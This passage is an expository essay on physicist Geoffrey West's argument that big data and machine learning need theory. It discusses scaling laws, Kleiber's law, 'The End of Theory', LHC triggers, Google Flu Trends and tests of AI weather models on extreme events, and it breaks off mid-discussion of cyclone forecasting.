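# Geoffrey West on big data, machine learning and the need for theory

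## Geoffrey West and the claim that data make theory obsolete

Geoffrey West is a theoretical physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Such systems, usually illustrated by cities, economies and living bodies, have many interacting, adapting parts, and their collective behaviour is hard to predict from those parts. Since 2013 West has argued that large datasets, and the computer methods that search them for patterns, are of limited use without a theory of what the data describe, and that relying on them alone can be dangerous. He was responding to a view then popular in business and computing that science with enough data needs no theories.

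West began as a particle physicist. According to *Geoffrey West*, a profile by the podcast host Joshua Spodek, he took his first degree at Cambridge in 1961 and his doctorate at Stanford in 1966, joined the Stanford faculty in 1970, and later led a new high-energy physics group at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 1993 the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and West's interests moved towards biology. In 1997 he and his collaborators published a paper in *Science* on how energy use and heart rate vary with the size of an animal. He joined the Santa Fe Institute in 2003, was its president from 2005 to 2009, and later looked for similar regularities in cities and companies.

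### Scaling laws

West studies regularities called scaling laws, which have the form Y = aX^b, where one quantity, Y, changes as a fixed power b of another, X. When b equals 1, doubling X doubles Y. When b is below 1, which West calls "sublinear", Y grows more slowly than X, and when b is above 1 ("superlinear"), Y grows faster.

The oldest example is Kleiber's law, which West explained in 2024 on the podcast The Great Simplification. Max Kleiber, a biologist at what is now the University of California, Davis, collected measurements of metabolic rate, the energy an animal needs to stay alive, for mammals from mice to elephants. When he plotted them against body mass on axes that go up by factors of ten, the points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 3/4. A straight line on such axes indicates a scaling law, Y = aX^b, because taking logarithms gives log Y = log a + b log X,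 where the slope b is the exponent.

With an exponent of 3/4, an animal with twice the mass of another needs 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times the energy, so it uses about 16 percent less per kilogram. West usually puts this more loosely, as a saving of 25 percent per doubling, which treats the difference between 3/4 and 1 as a percentage. The effect is large over a wide range of sizes. An elephant is perhaps 100,000 times heavier than a mouse, but it needs only 100,000^0.75, or about 5,600, times the food. The same weight of mice would eat about 18 times as much as the elephant; West, speaking from memory on the podcast, said 20.

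In cities, roads, petrol stations and other infrastructure grow more slowly than population, with an exponent below 1, while wages, patents and crime grow faster, with an exponent of roughly 1.15. West reports much the same value in every country where he and his colleagues could get data. His favourite illustration compares New York with Santa Fe. New York has about 100 times the population, and 100^1.15 is about 200, so it should produce about 200 times as many patents, or twice as many per person. West presents this as a fact about the two cities, but he gives no patent counts. The 200 comes from the formula, so the example is best read as an illustration of the law, not a test of it.

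In talks West often summarizes this as a "15 percent" rule: when a city doubles in size, each person gets 15 percent more of everything social, and the city saves 15 percent on infrastructure. The arithmetic is loose here too. Since 2^0.15 is about 1.11, the gain per person is about 11 percent. An exponent of 1.15 means that a city with 1 percent more people has about 1.15 percent more patents, but that ratio does not hold for a doubling. The error does not undermine the general point, but it compounds. Applying 15 percent at every doubling between Santa Fe and New York would predict about 250 times the patents instead of 200.

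Kleiber's law also illustrates the difference between a correlation, a mechanism and a theory, which is central to the dispute. The line on the graph shows a correlation, meaning that mass and energy use vary together, whatever the reason. A mechanism is the process that produces the pattern. West and his collaborators proposed that the pattern comes from the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies to cells. A theory is a compact set of principles from which many observations can be derived, including some that nobody has made yet. West wanted to derive the number 3/4 from the mathematics of such networks, and then to derive growth curves and lifespans from the same principles.

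Machine learning starts from the correlation. To fit Kleiber's line, a person or a computer chooses two numbers, a and b, that bring the line as close as possible to the measurements. In machine learning, a computer similarly adjusts a model's numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match a set of examples, and nobody writes the rules by hand. A biologist can ask why Kleiber's exponent is 3/4, but it is much less clear what to ask about millions of fitted numbers.

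"Big data" is a vaguer term. The plainest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* is large digital datasets that people analyse with computers, but what counts as large changes with every generation of machines. Some scholars therefore define big data by its use, as material from many sources that researchers can search and combine, often for purposes the original collectors never had in mind. This reuse matters more to West's argument than size does, because data collected for other purposes may not contain the answer to a researcher's question.

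### "The End of Theory"

The best-known statement of the view West opposes is *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), a short essay in the technology magazine *Wired* by its editor in chief. Anderson began with the statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. He reasoned that scientists had put up with wrong models because they had nothing better, and that they now had something better. He argued that once a dataset reaches petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), nobody can picture it whole, so the analyst has to treat it mathematically first and look for its context afterwards.

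Anderson used Google as evidence that this works. The company ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, without explaining why one page was better than another. It matched advertisements to pages without assumptions about either, and translated between languages that its software did not "know". Turning to science, Anderson granted the textbook rule that a correlation may be a coincidence and that a scientist must find the mechanism behind it before drawing conclusions. But he argued that this caution is out of date when there is enough data: "Correlation is enough." Researchers, he said, can feed the numbers to large computers and let algorithms find patterns without a hypothesis.

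Anderson also argued that the old method was already failing. Newton's physics turned out to be an approximation, quantum mechanics is presumably another, and theoretical physicists had drifted into speculation that no affordable experiment could check. In biology, the simple scheme of dominant and recessive genes had given way to complicated interactions between genes, proteins and environment. As biologists learned more, in his view, they got further from a model that could explain biology.

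Anderson's main scientific example was the geneticist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA from seawater in 2003 and from air in 2005, and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. Venter knew almost nothing about how they looked or lived, only that each had a stretch of DNA unlike any other in the database. Anderson still thought Venter had advanced biology more than anyone else of his generation.

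Anderson's argument is weakest where it moves from Google to science. By 2008 it was clear that a company could rank pages or place advertisements without knowing why its methods worked. Anderson concluded far more, that science can advance without "really any mechanistic explanation at all", and Venter's discoveries do not support that conclusion very well. An unfamiliar sequence indicates a new species only if one already knows that organisms inherit DNA and that differences in it track descent. Biologists had supplied that theory long before computers started comparing sequences. Still, the essay openly stated what many people in business half believed, and critics have quoted it ever since.

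A milder idea was circulating at the same time. The computer scientist Jim Gray had described data-intensive research as a "fourth paradigm" of science, and Hey, Tansley and Tolle later developed his idea in *The Fourth Paradigm*, a collection of essays from Microsoft Research. In this scheme, exploring massive datasets joins experiment, theory and computer simulation as a way of doing science, with its own tools and skills. It does not require anyone to give up theory. Later writing has not always distinguished the two ideas. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anderson and the Microsoft collection side by side as advocates of "the end of theory".

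### West's replies

West's first published reply was *Big Data Needs a Big Theory to Go with It*, a brief article in the May 2013 issue of *Scientific American*. In it he mostly calls for a general science of complex systems. The industrial age produced the laws of thermodynamics, he writes, and the digital age may need comparable laws of complexity. He argues that without such a framework, researchers do not know which data to collect, how much to collect, or what questions to ask of them. He names no opponent and does not mention machine learning, although he welcomes "new computational tools and techniques" for handling large databases.

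West was blunter on stage at the 2013 meeting of Techonomy, a conference on technology and business, where he called Anderson's essay "ludicrously absurd", according to the transcript in Worth. He described it as the most extreme version of the fourth paradigm, which he took to be the belief that people can understand complex systems only by assembling huge amounts of data, "and that's it". That description fits Anderson much better than Gray. West said he was discussing a five-year-old magazine piece because he kept hearing the same idea from people in politics and business, who hoped that data would cure everything. He added that no one can be against data. He also found the same arrogance on his own side, in the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark that all science is either physics or stamp collecting.

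That autumn the Santa Fe Institute devoted its annual symposium for trustees and business members to the subject. Its organiser, the neuroscientist Chris Wood, said in the institute's *Big data meets big theory at SFI's 2013 annual symposium* (2013) that the biggest misconception about big data was that the right data could answer every question. The programme from the Santa Fe Institute (2013) lists two talks on 1 November, one by the astronomer Alexander Szalay on the fourth paradigm and one by West titled "Big Data Needs Big Theory; Paradigm 4.0 or Just 3.1?" West borrowed the numbering of software versions to ask whether data-intensive research is a new kind of science or a modest upgrade of the previous kind. That is a fairer question to put to Gray's followers than anything in West's attack on Anderson.

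In *Scale*, his 2017 book for general readers, West objects to Anderson's essay again, but he also expects large datasets, such as records of mobile phone calls, to yield new and testable knowledge about social networks and cities. A reviewer at Ramapo College read him as supporting the rush towards big data and artificial intelligence while doubting that either would replace theories. The same year, West gave the keynote address at the user conference of Esri, a maker of mapping software, and Ball interviewed him for the company's website in *Q&A*. In the interview he disagreed with "computer scientists and others" who say that underlying principles are no longer necessary because the data are enough on their own. West called that position dangerous and described the dispute as one of the battles he fights.

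Since then he has said little in public on the subject. In the long 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification, he talked about energy, cities and ageing, and never mentioned artificial intelligence. Peter Hinssen's March 2026 interview with him, *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies*, has a passage on small firms that run hundreds of AI agents, but the thoughts in it are Hinssen's. West himself worried that innovation may be outrunning people's ability to adapt, perhaps leaving a small elite in control. He does not appear to have published any view on large language models, so anyone who applies his argument to them, for or against, is extending it.

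The closest West comes to a position on machine learning is a technical paper he co-wrote. *Predicting Company Growth using Scaling Theory Informed Machine Learning* (Tao, Cappelli and colleagues, 2024) applies scaling theory and machine learning together to the accounts of North American public companies from 1950 to 2019. West is one of seven authors, so the paper is only indirect evidence of his views, but it shows that he is willing to put his name to work that combines the two methods.

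The theoretical half is an equation from earlier work by Jiang Zhang, another of the authors, and his colleagues. A company's assets, A, grow by its net profit plus whatever it adds in liabilities. Both quantities follow scaling laws in the data: profit is c_I·A^β_I and liabilities are c_L·A^β_L, where the c's and β's are constants estimated from the accounts. Putting these into the balance sheet and solving for the rate of growth gives

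dA/dt = c_I·A^β_I / (1 − c_L·β_L·A^(β_L − 1)).

The equation predicts how an idealised company of a given size should grow. Real companies deviate from this prediction, and asset forecasts made with the equation alone were off by around 20 percent. Tao and colleagues therefore trained machine learning models to predict only the difference between a company's actual figures and the equation's forecast.

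Across 16 financial measures, combining the scaling equation with machine learning worked better than using either alone. The equation worked best for large, stable companies, whose growth mostly follows the trend, while machine learning contributed more for small ones, where fluctuations dominate. Tao and colleagues concluded that machine learning alone did not capture structure that the equation supplied. They also found that companies' departures from the scaling laws contained patterns that the theory had left out and a computer could learn, especially when companies fell below their expected growth.

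## Why West says data need theory

West's three main claims are that researchers without a framework do not know what to measure, that finding a pattern in data does not explain it, and that a pattern nobody understands is a poor guide to conditions outside the data. He takes most of his evidence from physics, but he worries mostly about how data are used in economics and politics.

### Choosing what to measure

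West argues that nobody collects data without assumptions. In his Techonomy talk, transcribed in Worth, he said that "there is no such thing as virgin data", because anyone who installs a sensor has already decided what is worth measuring and where. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN. By his figures, it has 150 million sensors and produces 600 million collisions a second. Recording everything would take 150 million petabytes a year, and physicists keep about 200 petabytes. He says they can do this only because theory lets them recognise most of the data as useless.

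West said physicists keep 0.001 percent of the data, but 200 petabytes out of 150 million is about 0.00013 percent. The figure of 200 petabytes is probably too high as well. CERN puts the output of the LHC experiments at about 90 petabytes a year, and Harris (2025), in *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC*, reported that the total had only just reached 1,000 petabytes after more than 15 years. Both corrections support West's point, because they mean physicists discard even more of the data than he said.

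They do it with a filter called a trigger. At CMS, one of the collider's two large general-purpose detectors, the first stage of the trigger cuts 40 million events a second to 100,000, with 3.8 microseconds for each decision. A conventional trigger selects events with a feature that physicists have specified in advance, such as a large total momentum in the sprays of particles known as jets. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), such triggers are very efficient for known signals but of little use in a broad search for unknown ones. West does not mention this drawback of selecting data by theory. Rejected events cannot be recovered, so a filter built on an incomplete theory may discard evidence against that theory.

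CMS physicists have started to address this with machine learning. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, describes two programs, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that now run in the first stage of the trigger. Both use autoencoders, neural networks that compress an event into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. Physicists train them on a random sample of collisions, nearly all of them ordinary. The autoencoders therefore rebuild ordinary events well and unusual ones badly, so physicists can use the size of the error to score how unusual an event is without specifying what a new particle would look like. In 2024 the two programs selected more than four billion events for permanent storage, and the events that only they selected made up less than 1 percent of the first stage's output. ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, now has a similar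 trigger, but Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that its first stage was accepting one event a second, against a target of 500.

Physicists have not yet searched the four billion events for new particles. CMS tried five anomaly-detection methods on pairs of jets in older data, from 2016 to 2018, and found no significant excess. The methods were more sensitive than a general search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than a search designed for one known signal. In a separate test, one of these methods identified the top quark, discovered in 1995, in unlabeled data.

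These results count against a strong reading of West's claim, because physicists can evidently select data without a hypothesis about what they will find. They still need a framework, which is the word West uses more often. AXOL1TL works on muons, jets and energy totals, which are categories from particle physics. CICADA works on raw energy deposits, but physicists had to decide to build an instrument that measures energy. When the unlabelled search found an object with a mass of about 173 gigaelectronvolts that decayed into three parts, only someone who knew the existing theory could identify it as a top quark. Giacalone notes that the anomaly triggers extend the conventional ones and do not replace them.

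### From Brahe to Newton

West uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom he calls "the father of big data", to show what theory adds to a pattern. Brahe spent years measuring the positions of the planets, and his assistant Johannes Kepler found regularities in the measurements. One of these is a scaling law, which states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.

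Isaac Newton later derived the rule from his laws of motion and gravitation. For a circular orbit the derivation is short. The Sun's gravity, GMm/r², has to supply the force that keeps a planet of mass m moving in a circle, which is 4π²mr/T². Setting the two equal gives

T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

This is Kepler's law, but with a constant that depends on M, the mass of the body at the centre. The planets' orbits alone do not reveal this dependence. The
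 equation therefore also applies to Jupiter's moons, with Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, and to artificial satellites, which were first launched centuries later. West describes such equations as a summary of an infinite amount of data. In a 2018 Physics Today interview, *Geoffrey West on the universal laws of growth*, he said that a physicist would never regard Kepler's laws as an explanation of how planets move.

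James Clerk Maxwell's work is even better evidence for West, because there were no data to search. In the 1860s Maxwell combined the known laws of electricity and magnetism into one set of equations, which implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through empty space as waves. He calculated their speed from laboratory measurements of electricity and magnetism and found that it was close to the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s. West doubts that anyone would have thought of them just by collecting more measurements of charges and magnets.

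However, West chose examples that favour his argument. Planets and electromagnetic fields obey short equations, but he concedes that we don't yet know whether cells, cities and markets do. Data also played a larger part in this history than his slogan suggests. Newton explained regularities that Kepler had found, and Kepler needed Brahe's measurements to find them.

### Prediction outside the data

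West accepts that correlations are often good enough for short-term prediction, but he told Ball that extrapolating from data becomes suspect in long-term strategy, where effects feed back on their causes. In *Scale* he says that economists similarly forecast fairly well while the economy is stable but have a dismal record of predicting crashes and other major changes.

West's example of a misleading correlation compares US spending on science, space and technology with the number of US suicides by hanging, strangulation and suffocation, starting in 1999. He mistakenly writes that both fell. McGill University explains that they rose together, with a correlation of 0.99. The comparison comes from Tyler Vigen, a Harvard Law School student who collected thousands of such coincidences on a website.

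Coincidences like this are easy to find. Any two quantities that rise steadily for a decade will correlate strongly, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of series. With 1,000 series, there are 499,500 pairs. More data therefore bring more false matches, which is a problem for Anderson's claim that correlation is enough once the data are large.

But the example does not fit West's distinction between short and long periods very well. Someone who used science spending to forecast these suicides would have done well for about ten years. Cutting the science budget, however, would not have prevented any of them, even in the short term. Knowing the mechanism matters most when people want to change an outcome, whether soon or years later.

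West also applies the argument to size. The Wright brothers were bicycle builders who knew little science and relied on intuition and a crude wind tunnel. West says that nobody could have scaled their aircraft up to Boeing's Dreamliner without the laws of aerodynamics and the physics of materials. One reason is that doubling every dimension of an aircraft multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by about eight, so a design that flies when small may not fly when large. The example supports West on extrapolation, but it also shows that an invention need not wait for a full theory, because the Wrights flew before they had one. Boeing had the physics it needed, but West points out that the Dreamliner was still years late because the company did not understand the complexity of the worldwide supplier network it had created.

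### When a city can do without theory

Luís Bettencourt, who worked with West on cities at the Santa Fe Institute, has given a more exact account of when data are enough. In *The Uses of Big Data in Cities* (2014), he recalls a lecture by the engineer Richard Murray about a self-driving car built by a team at Caltech. Bettencourt assumed that the car would need a model of human behaviour, because people do stupid things on the road. Murray said it did not. People behave unpredictably over seconds, but the car measures and responds in milliseconds, so it has time to brake or get out of the way.

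A city can run its buses on the same principle. A dispatcher who knows the gaps between buses can add or remove vehicles as soon as waiting times drift from the target, without any theory of why people travel. In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Bettencourt gives three conditions for this to work: a clear, measurable goal, continuous local measurements, and a simple way to correct the system. Transport, firefighting and rubbish collection meet these conditions, but education and poverty do not, because they change over decades and people disagree about what to measure. Causes also run in both directions, so a city's good infrastructure may be a cause of its wealth or a result of it.

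This improves on West's rule about short and long periods, since what matters is how fast people can respond compared with how fast the problem develops, so better technology can move a problem from one group to the other. Bettencourt warns, though, that the car's method works while most other drivers are human, and that new instabilities would appear if most cars reacted in milliseconds. He sees a preview of them in stock markets where algorithms trade with each other.

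Bettencourt also argues that no amount of data would let a planner find the best detailed plan for a whole city. The number of possible arrangements grows so fast with population that checking them all for a city of a million people would take a number of steps with millions of digits. He compares the task to chess or Go with millions of pieces. But computers play both games extremely well without checking every position. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Bettencourt's argument therefore rules out finding the best plan by brute force, but a computer might still find a good one. The greater obstacle is that a city, unlike Go, has no fixed rules or agreed way to win.

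### What a "big theory" would be

In Scientific American, West hopes for a general theory of complex systems that gives "coarse-grained descriptions", which cover a system's average or overall behaviour and leave out the detail of its parts. He does not expect it to predict events in detail, even for these slower problems. His model is thermodynamics, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following individual molecules. Similarly, he thinks a theory ought to give the probability of a financial crash in the next few years, but will never give the date of the next one.

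Such a forecast would be useful but hard to check, because crashes are rare and it might take many decades to learn whether its probabilities were right. A statistician can estimate a probability without a theory by counting how often crashes have happened before. A big theory would have to give better forecasts than that count, and West's article offers no forecast to compare with it.

West's best example is the derivation of Kleiber's 3/4 exponent that he published in 1997 with the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist. According to *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, the model assumes that evolution has minimised the energy animals lose in moving blood and other supplies around the body, that the supply network reaches the whole body, and that capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, are the same size in every warm-blooded animal.

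In the model, one large vessel leaves the heart and splits into n branches, each of which splits into n more, down to the capillaries. For the network to fill the body at every level, each branch must be n^(−1/3) times as long as its parent. To keep energy losses low, the branches together must have the same cross-sectional area as their parent, so each is n^(−1/2) times as wide.

The rest is a sum. Because the total cross-section is the same at every level, the volume of blood, V, equals that cross-section times the distance from the heart to a capillary. The cross-section is proportional to the number of capillaries, N. The distance depends mostly on the longest vessels and grows roughly as N^(1/3). This gives

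V ∝ N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3).

Blood volume is proportional to body mass, M, so the number of capillaries, N, is proportional to M^(3/4). Every capillary delivers the same supply, so the metabolic rate, B, is proportional to N, and B ∝ M^(3/4). A larger animal has longer supply lines and needs more blood for each capillary. Since blood makes up the same share of body mass in large and small animals, the larger animal has fewer capillaries per kilogram.

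The derivation meets West's standard for a theory because it leads to further results. For example, he reports that the same framework produces a growth curve for the rat that agrees well with measurements, including the point at which the rat stops growing.

The weakness is in the assumptions. *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* notes that in the outer parts of the circulation, vessels narrow by a factor of n^(−1/3) at each split, not n^(−1/2). If they did so throughout the body, the sum above would give an exponent close to 1. The step from blood volume to body mass is also unsettled. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) says that West and his colleagues derived the proportionality between the two, whereas it assumes this proportionality on the evidence that blood is about 7 percent of body mass across mammals. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*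 (2026), a review, also introduces it as a separate final step. *The Scaling of Maximum and Basal Metabolic Rates of Mammals and Birds* reports that the original assumptions do not consistently yield 3/4. It also points out that the maximum metabolic rate scales with an exponent of about 0.86, so 3/4 describes only animals at rest.

Researchers have also derived the 3/4 exponent in other ways. *Exploration of Network Scaling* (2012) describes a general model in which any efficient transport network in D dimensions gives an exponent of at most D/(D + 1), which is 3/4 in three dimensions. The model doesn't require a fractal network, one whose small branches look like its large ones. The physicist Jayanth Banavar, who has worked on rival explanations, reviewed *Scale* in *Physics Today* (*An intriguing take on complexity*, 2018). He found West's case for fractal networks unconvincing and objected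 that West presents the matter as closed.

Even the 3/4 exponent is disputed. An older rule gives 2/3, because an animal loses heat through its surface, which grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. From a mouse to an elephant, the two rules' predictions of energy use diverge by a factor of about 2.6, so good data should distinguish them. But Kleiber's 1932 study covered only 13 species, from a dove to a steer, and *A common origin for 3/4- and 2/3-power rules in metabolic scaling* (2015) treats both exponents as rules that need explaining. *Flow similarity, stochastic branching, and quarter power scaling in plants* (2015) concludes that mismatches between data, assumptions and predictions have kept the network model from wide acceptance. West's own warning about correlations applies here, because if several mechanisms lead to 3/4, finding 3/4 does not show which of them is at work.

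### Objections to West's wider theory

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought West had not supplied the theory that West himself called for. Reviewing *Scale* in The New York Review of Books, Dyson wrote that West's group could play the part of a modern Kepler but came nowhere near a modern Newton, and that "a collection of scaling laws is not a theory". Dyson thought a theory of complexity would answer deeper questions, such as why there are ten thousand species of birds but only five thousand of mammals. That standard is too high, since Newton's theory does not explain why the Sun has the number of planets it has. Dyson also accepted the network explanation of Kleiber's law more readily than many specialists do.

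Dyson's criticism is more persuasive on cities and companies. He argued that accurate scaling laws come from simple structures, such as regularly branching blood vessels, and that cities are only roughly hierarchical. The exponents for cities vary accordingly. *Scale* gives 1.15 for patents in the United States and 1.2 for crimes in Japan. If one city is 100 times larger than another, those exponents predict about 200 times as many patents and 250 times as many crimes. The exponent can also depend on where a statistician draws the city's boundary, because a narrow boundary may leave commuters out of the population while counting the wages they earn inside it.

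West has evidence of a mechanism. He argues that wages and patents grow faster than population because people in larger cities have more contact with each other. If so, contacts should grow at the same rate as wages and patents, and he and researchers at MIT checked this with billions of phone records. In both Britain and Portugal, the exponent for phone calls was about 1.15. This is a proper test, since the idea could have failed it. But West still needs to explain why contacts should grow with that exponent.

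Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, reject the idea of a physics of society. They place West in a tradition that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte, and argue that it has produced very little. They object mainly because people, unlike molecules, can learn about any regularity that scientists find in their behaviour and then change that behaviour. They conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. Yet they grant that scaling laws apply reasonably well to cities, because people live in physical space. The objection is much more damaging to West's hopes for financial markets. If investors believed a published estimate that a crash was likely, they might sell and cause one, or reduce their debts and prevent it.

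West usually responds to exceptions by saying that a theory describes an ideal case. He told Physics Today about a biologist who asked how his work could apply to crayfish. West replied that general principles give a baseline, and that a researcher should then study how a particular animal or city departs from it. This approach is sensible, and Tao and colleagues did much the same with companies. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, unless West says in advance how large a departure would count against it.

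West's most ambitious extrapolation is about growth. Suppose an economy of size Y grows at a rate dY/dt = kY^β, where k is a constant and β is greater than 1, as it is for wages and patents in cities. Then Y becomes infinite after a time of 1/[(β − 1)kY₀^(β−1)], where Y₀ is the starting size. Since that is impossible, West concludes that growth must end in collapse unless a major innovation restarts the process. A larger starting size makes the time shorter, so each innovation has to come sooner than the last.

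For years West could not test a version of this theory for the whole planet. On The Great Simplification in 2024, he said that the work had been "devoid of data" and that he had put it aside until he came across global figures, going back to the 1950s, compiled by the Australian scientist Will Steffen. He said that his equations agree "beautifully" with these figures, but he did not give the equations, and he called the results "postdictions" because the events had already happened. The agreement is weak support for West's mechanism, because nearly all of Steffen's curves rise steeply and many different equations can fit curves of that shape. A stronger test would be a forecast of the next few decades that differs from a simple continuation of the curves.

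## Whether machine learning can replace theory

The claim that machine learning can replace theory may mean that prediction can do without theory, that a trained model is itself a theory, or that machines can produce theories. West's argument conflicts with the first two ideas. It leaves room for the third, because he says that data need a theory without saying that a person has to supply it.

### Google Flu Trends

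For several years the standard example of prediction without theory was Google Flu Trends, a service that Google launched in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best. It then fitted a straight line,

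log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b·log(Q/(1 − Q)),

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that use the chosen queries. Nothing about how flu spreads, or why people search for it, went into the formula.

At first, Google's estimates reportedly agreed with the CDC's figures to 97 percent. In February 2013, however, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) investigated the failure. Lazer, a political scientist, wrote that the service had overestimated that winter's peak by 130 percent and that its estimates had been far too high for three years.

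Lazer and colleagues gave two causes. One was "big data hubris", the assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection instead of adding to it. The other was that Google kept changing its search engine and people kept changing how they used it, so the same query did not always mean the same thing. News coverage probably made matters worse, because healthy people also search for flu when it is in the headlines.

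This case supports West less than it first appears to. Lazer and colleagues thought Google could have largely avoided the errors by adding the CDC's own recent figures and continually recalibrating the formula. Those changes require better statistics but no theory of flu. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the best-known study of its errors followed an unusual season in which the errors were much larger than before. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

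### More data and more coincidences

Three years after West's article, the chemist Peter Coveney and two co-authors extended his slogan to machine learning in *Big data need big theory too* (Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield, 2016). They argued that neural networks, however sophisticated, "merely fit curves to existing data". They thought such methods could interpolate, or fill gaps within the range of their data, but not extrapolate beyond it, and they expected many of the correlations the methods find to be false.

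Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, took the problem of chance correlations further by citing a proof by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as a dataset grows. To see how this can happen, suppose that one in a thousand pairs of unrelated quantities correlates strongly by chance. A dataset with 1,000 quantities then has about 500 false correlations, and one with 10,000 has about 50,000. If the number of real relationships grows only in proportion to the number of quantities, it rises tenfold while the number of false correlations rises a hundredfold.

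This applies to adding more quantities, whereas adding more observations of the same quantities usually helps, because coincidences tend to disappear and the error in an average shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Succi and Coveney replied that complex systems often don't follow this rule, because their events influence each other and extreme ones are common. Estimating how extreme events behave can then take far more data. Halving the error in an ordinary average takes four times as many observations, but Succi and Coveney put the figure at 2⁸, or 256 times, for a statistic that depends on the eighth power of each observation.

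Their argument is a good reason to distrust a search like Google's, which compared millions of candidates with a few years of flu figures. It is less persuasive against machine learning in general. Developers normally test a model on data kept out of its training, and a coincidental pattern is unlikely to hold in that data. But the test data usually come from the same conditions as the training data, so a good score does not show that a model can extrapolate. Weather forecasting has since provided a harder test.

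### Weather forecasting

Coveney and colleagues used weather forecasting as an example of what theory can do, since solving the equations of fluid motion works much better than averaging past weather for the same date. Learned weather models use a third method, in which developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, typically six. The network then uses its own prediction as the next input, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

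Machine-learning weather models now outperform physics-based ones on most standard measures. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compares WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model, with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that gives a range of possible outcomes. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the DeepMind model's average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the ensemble.

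Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that a learned model called FGN predicted the location of about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but underestimated their peak winds. Because global weather data are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds, Alet and colleagues also trained their model on an expert-compiled database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. It then predicted wind speed better than a specialised US physics-based model. The improvement came partly from knowing which measurements were missing, which is close to West's point about choosing what to measure.

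Researchers disagree more about whether learned models can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at places where temperature or wind in 2020 broke the local record for that month. Heat records alone numbered 162,751, counting each grid point and time separately. Three leading learned models were mostly better than ECMWF's physics-based model on ordinary weather but worse on records, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

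However, their test compared single forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40, which will be two degrees too low on the days that reach 42. A test restricted to the hottest days will always show this error. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to such choices in scoring. The physics-based model predicts records more often, so it does well when a test counts only the records that occurred, and less well when false alarms count heavily.

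In October 2026 two teams tested learned ensembles, which give probabilities instead of a single value. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four of them with ECMWF's ensemble on weather in 2022. The learned ensembles were better for record heat and cold at almost every forecast range and for almost every margin by which records were broken. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because ECMWF's ensemble predicted too many large records. For wind, it shrank. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found the same advantage for heat in every region and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations. The results for heat and cold contradict Zhang and colleagues, who had expected learned ensembles to have much the same trouble as the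 single forecasts.

These were all local records, though, and a temperature that has never occurred in one place may be common in another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a stricter test. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers trained versions of FourCastNet, a learned model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger; for another, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They then tested both on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

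The version trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on ordinary weather and storm paths, but it could not predict the storms' strength. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre. In these data, the central pressure of a Category 5 storm falls below about 970 hectopascals, but the forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. The smaller dataset was not the cause, because the version trained with data removed at random performed fairly well.

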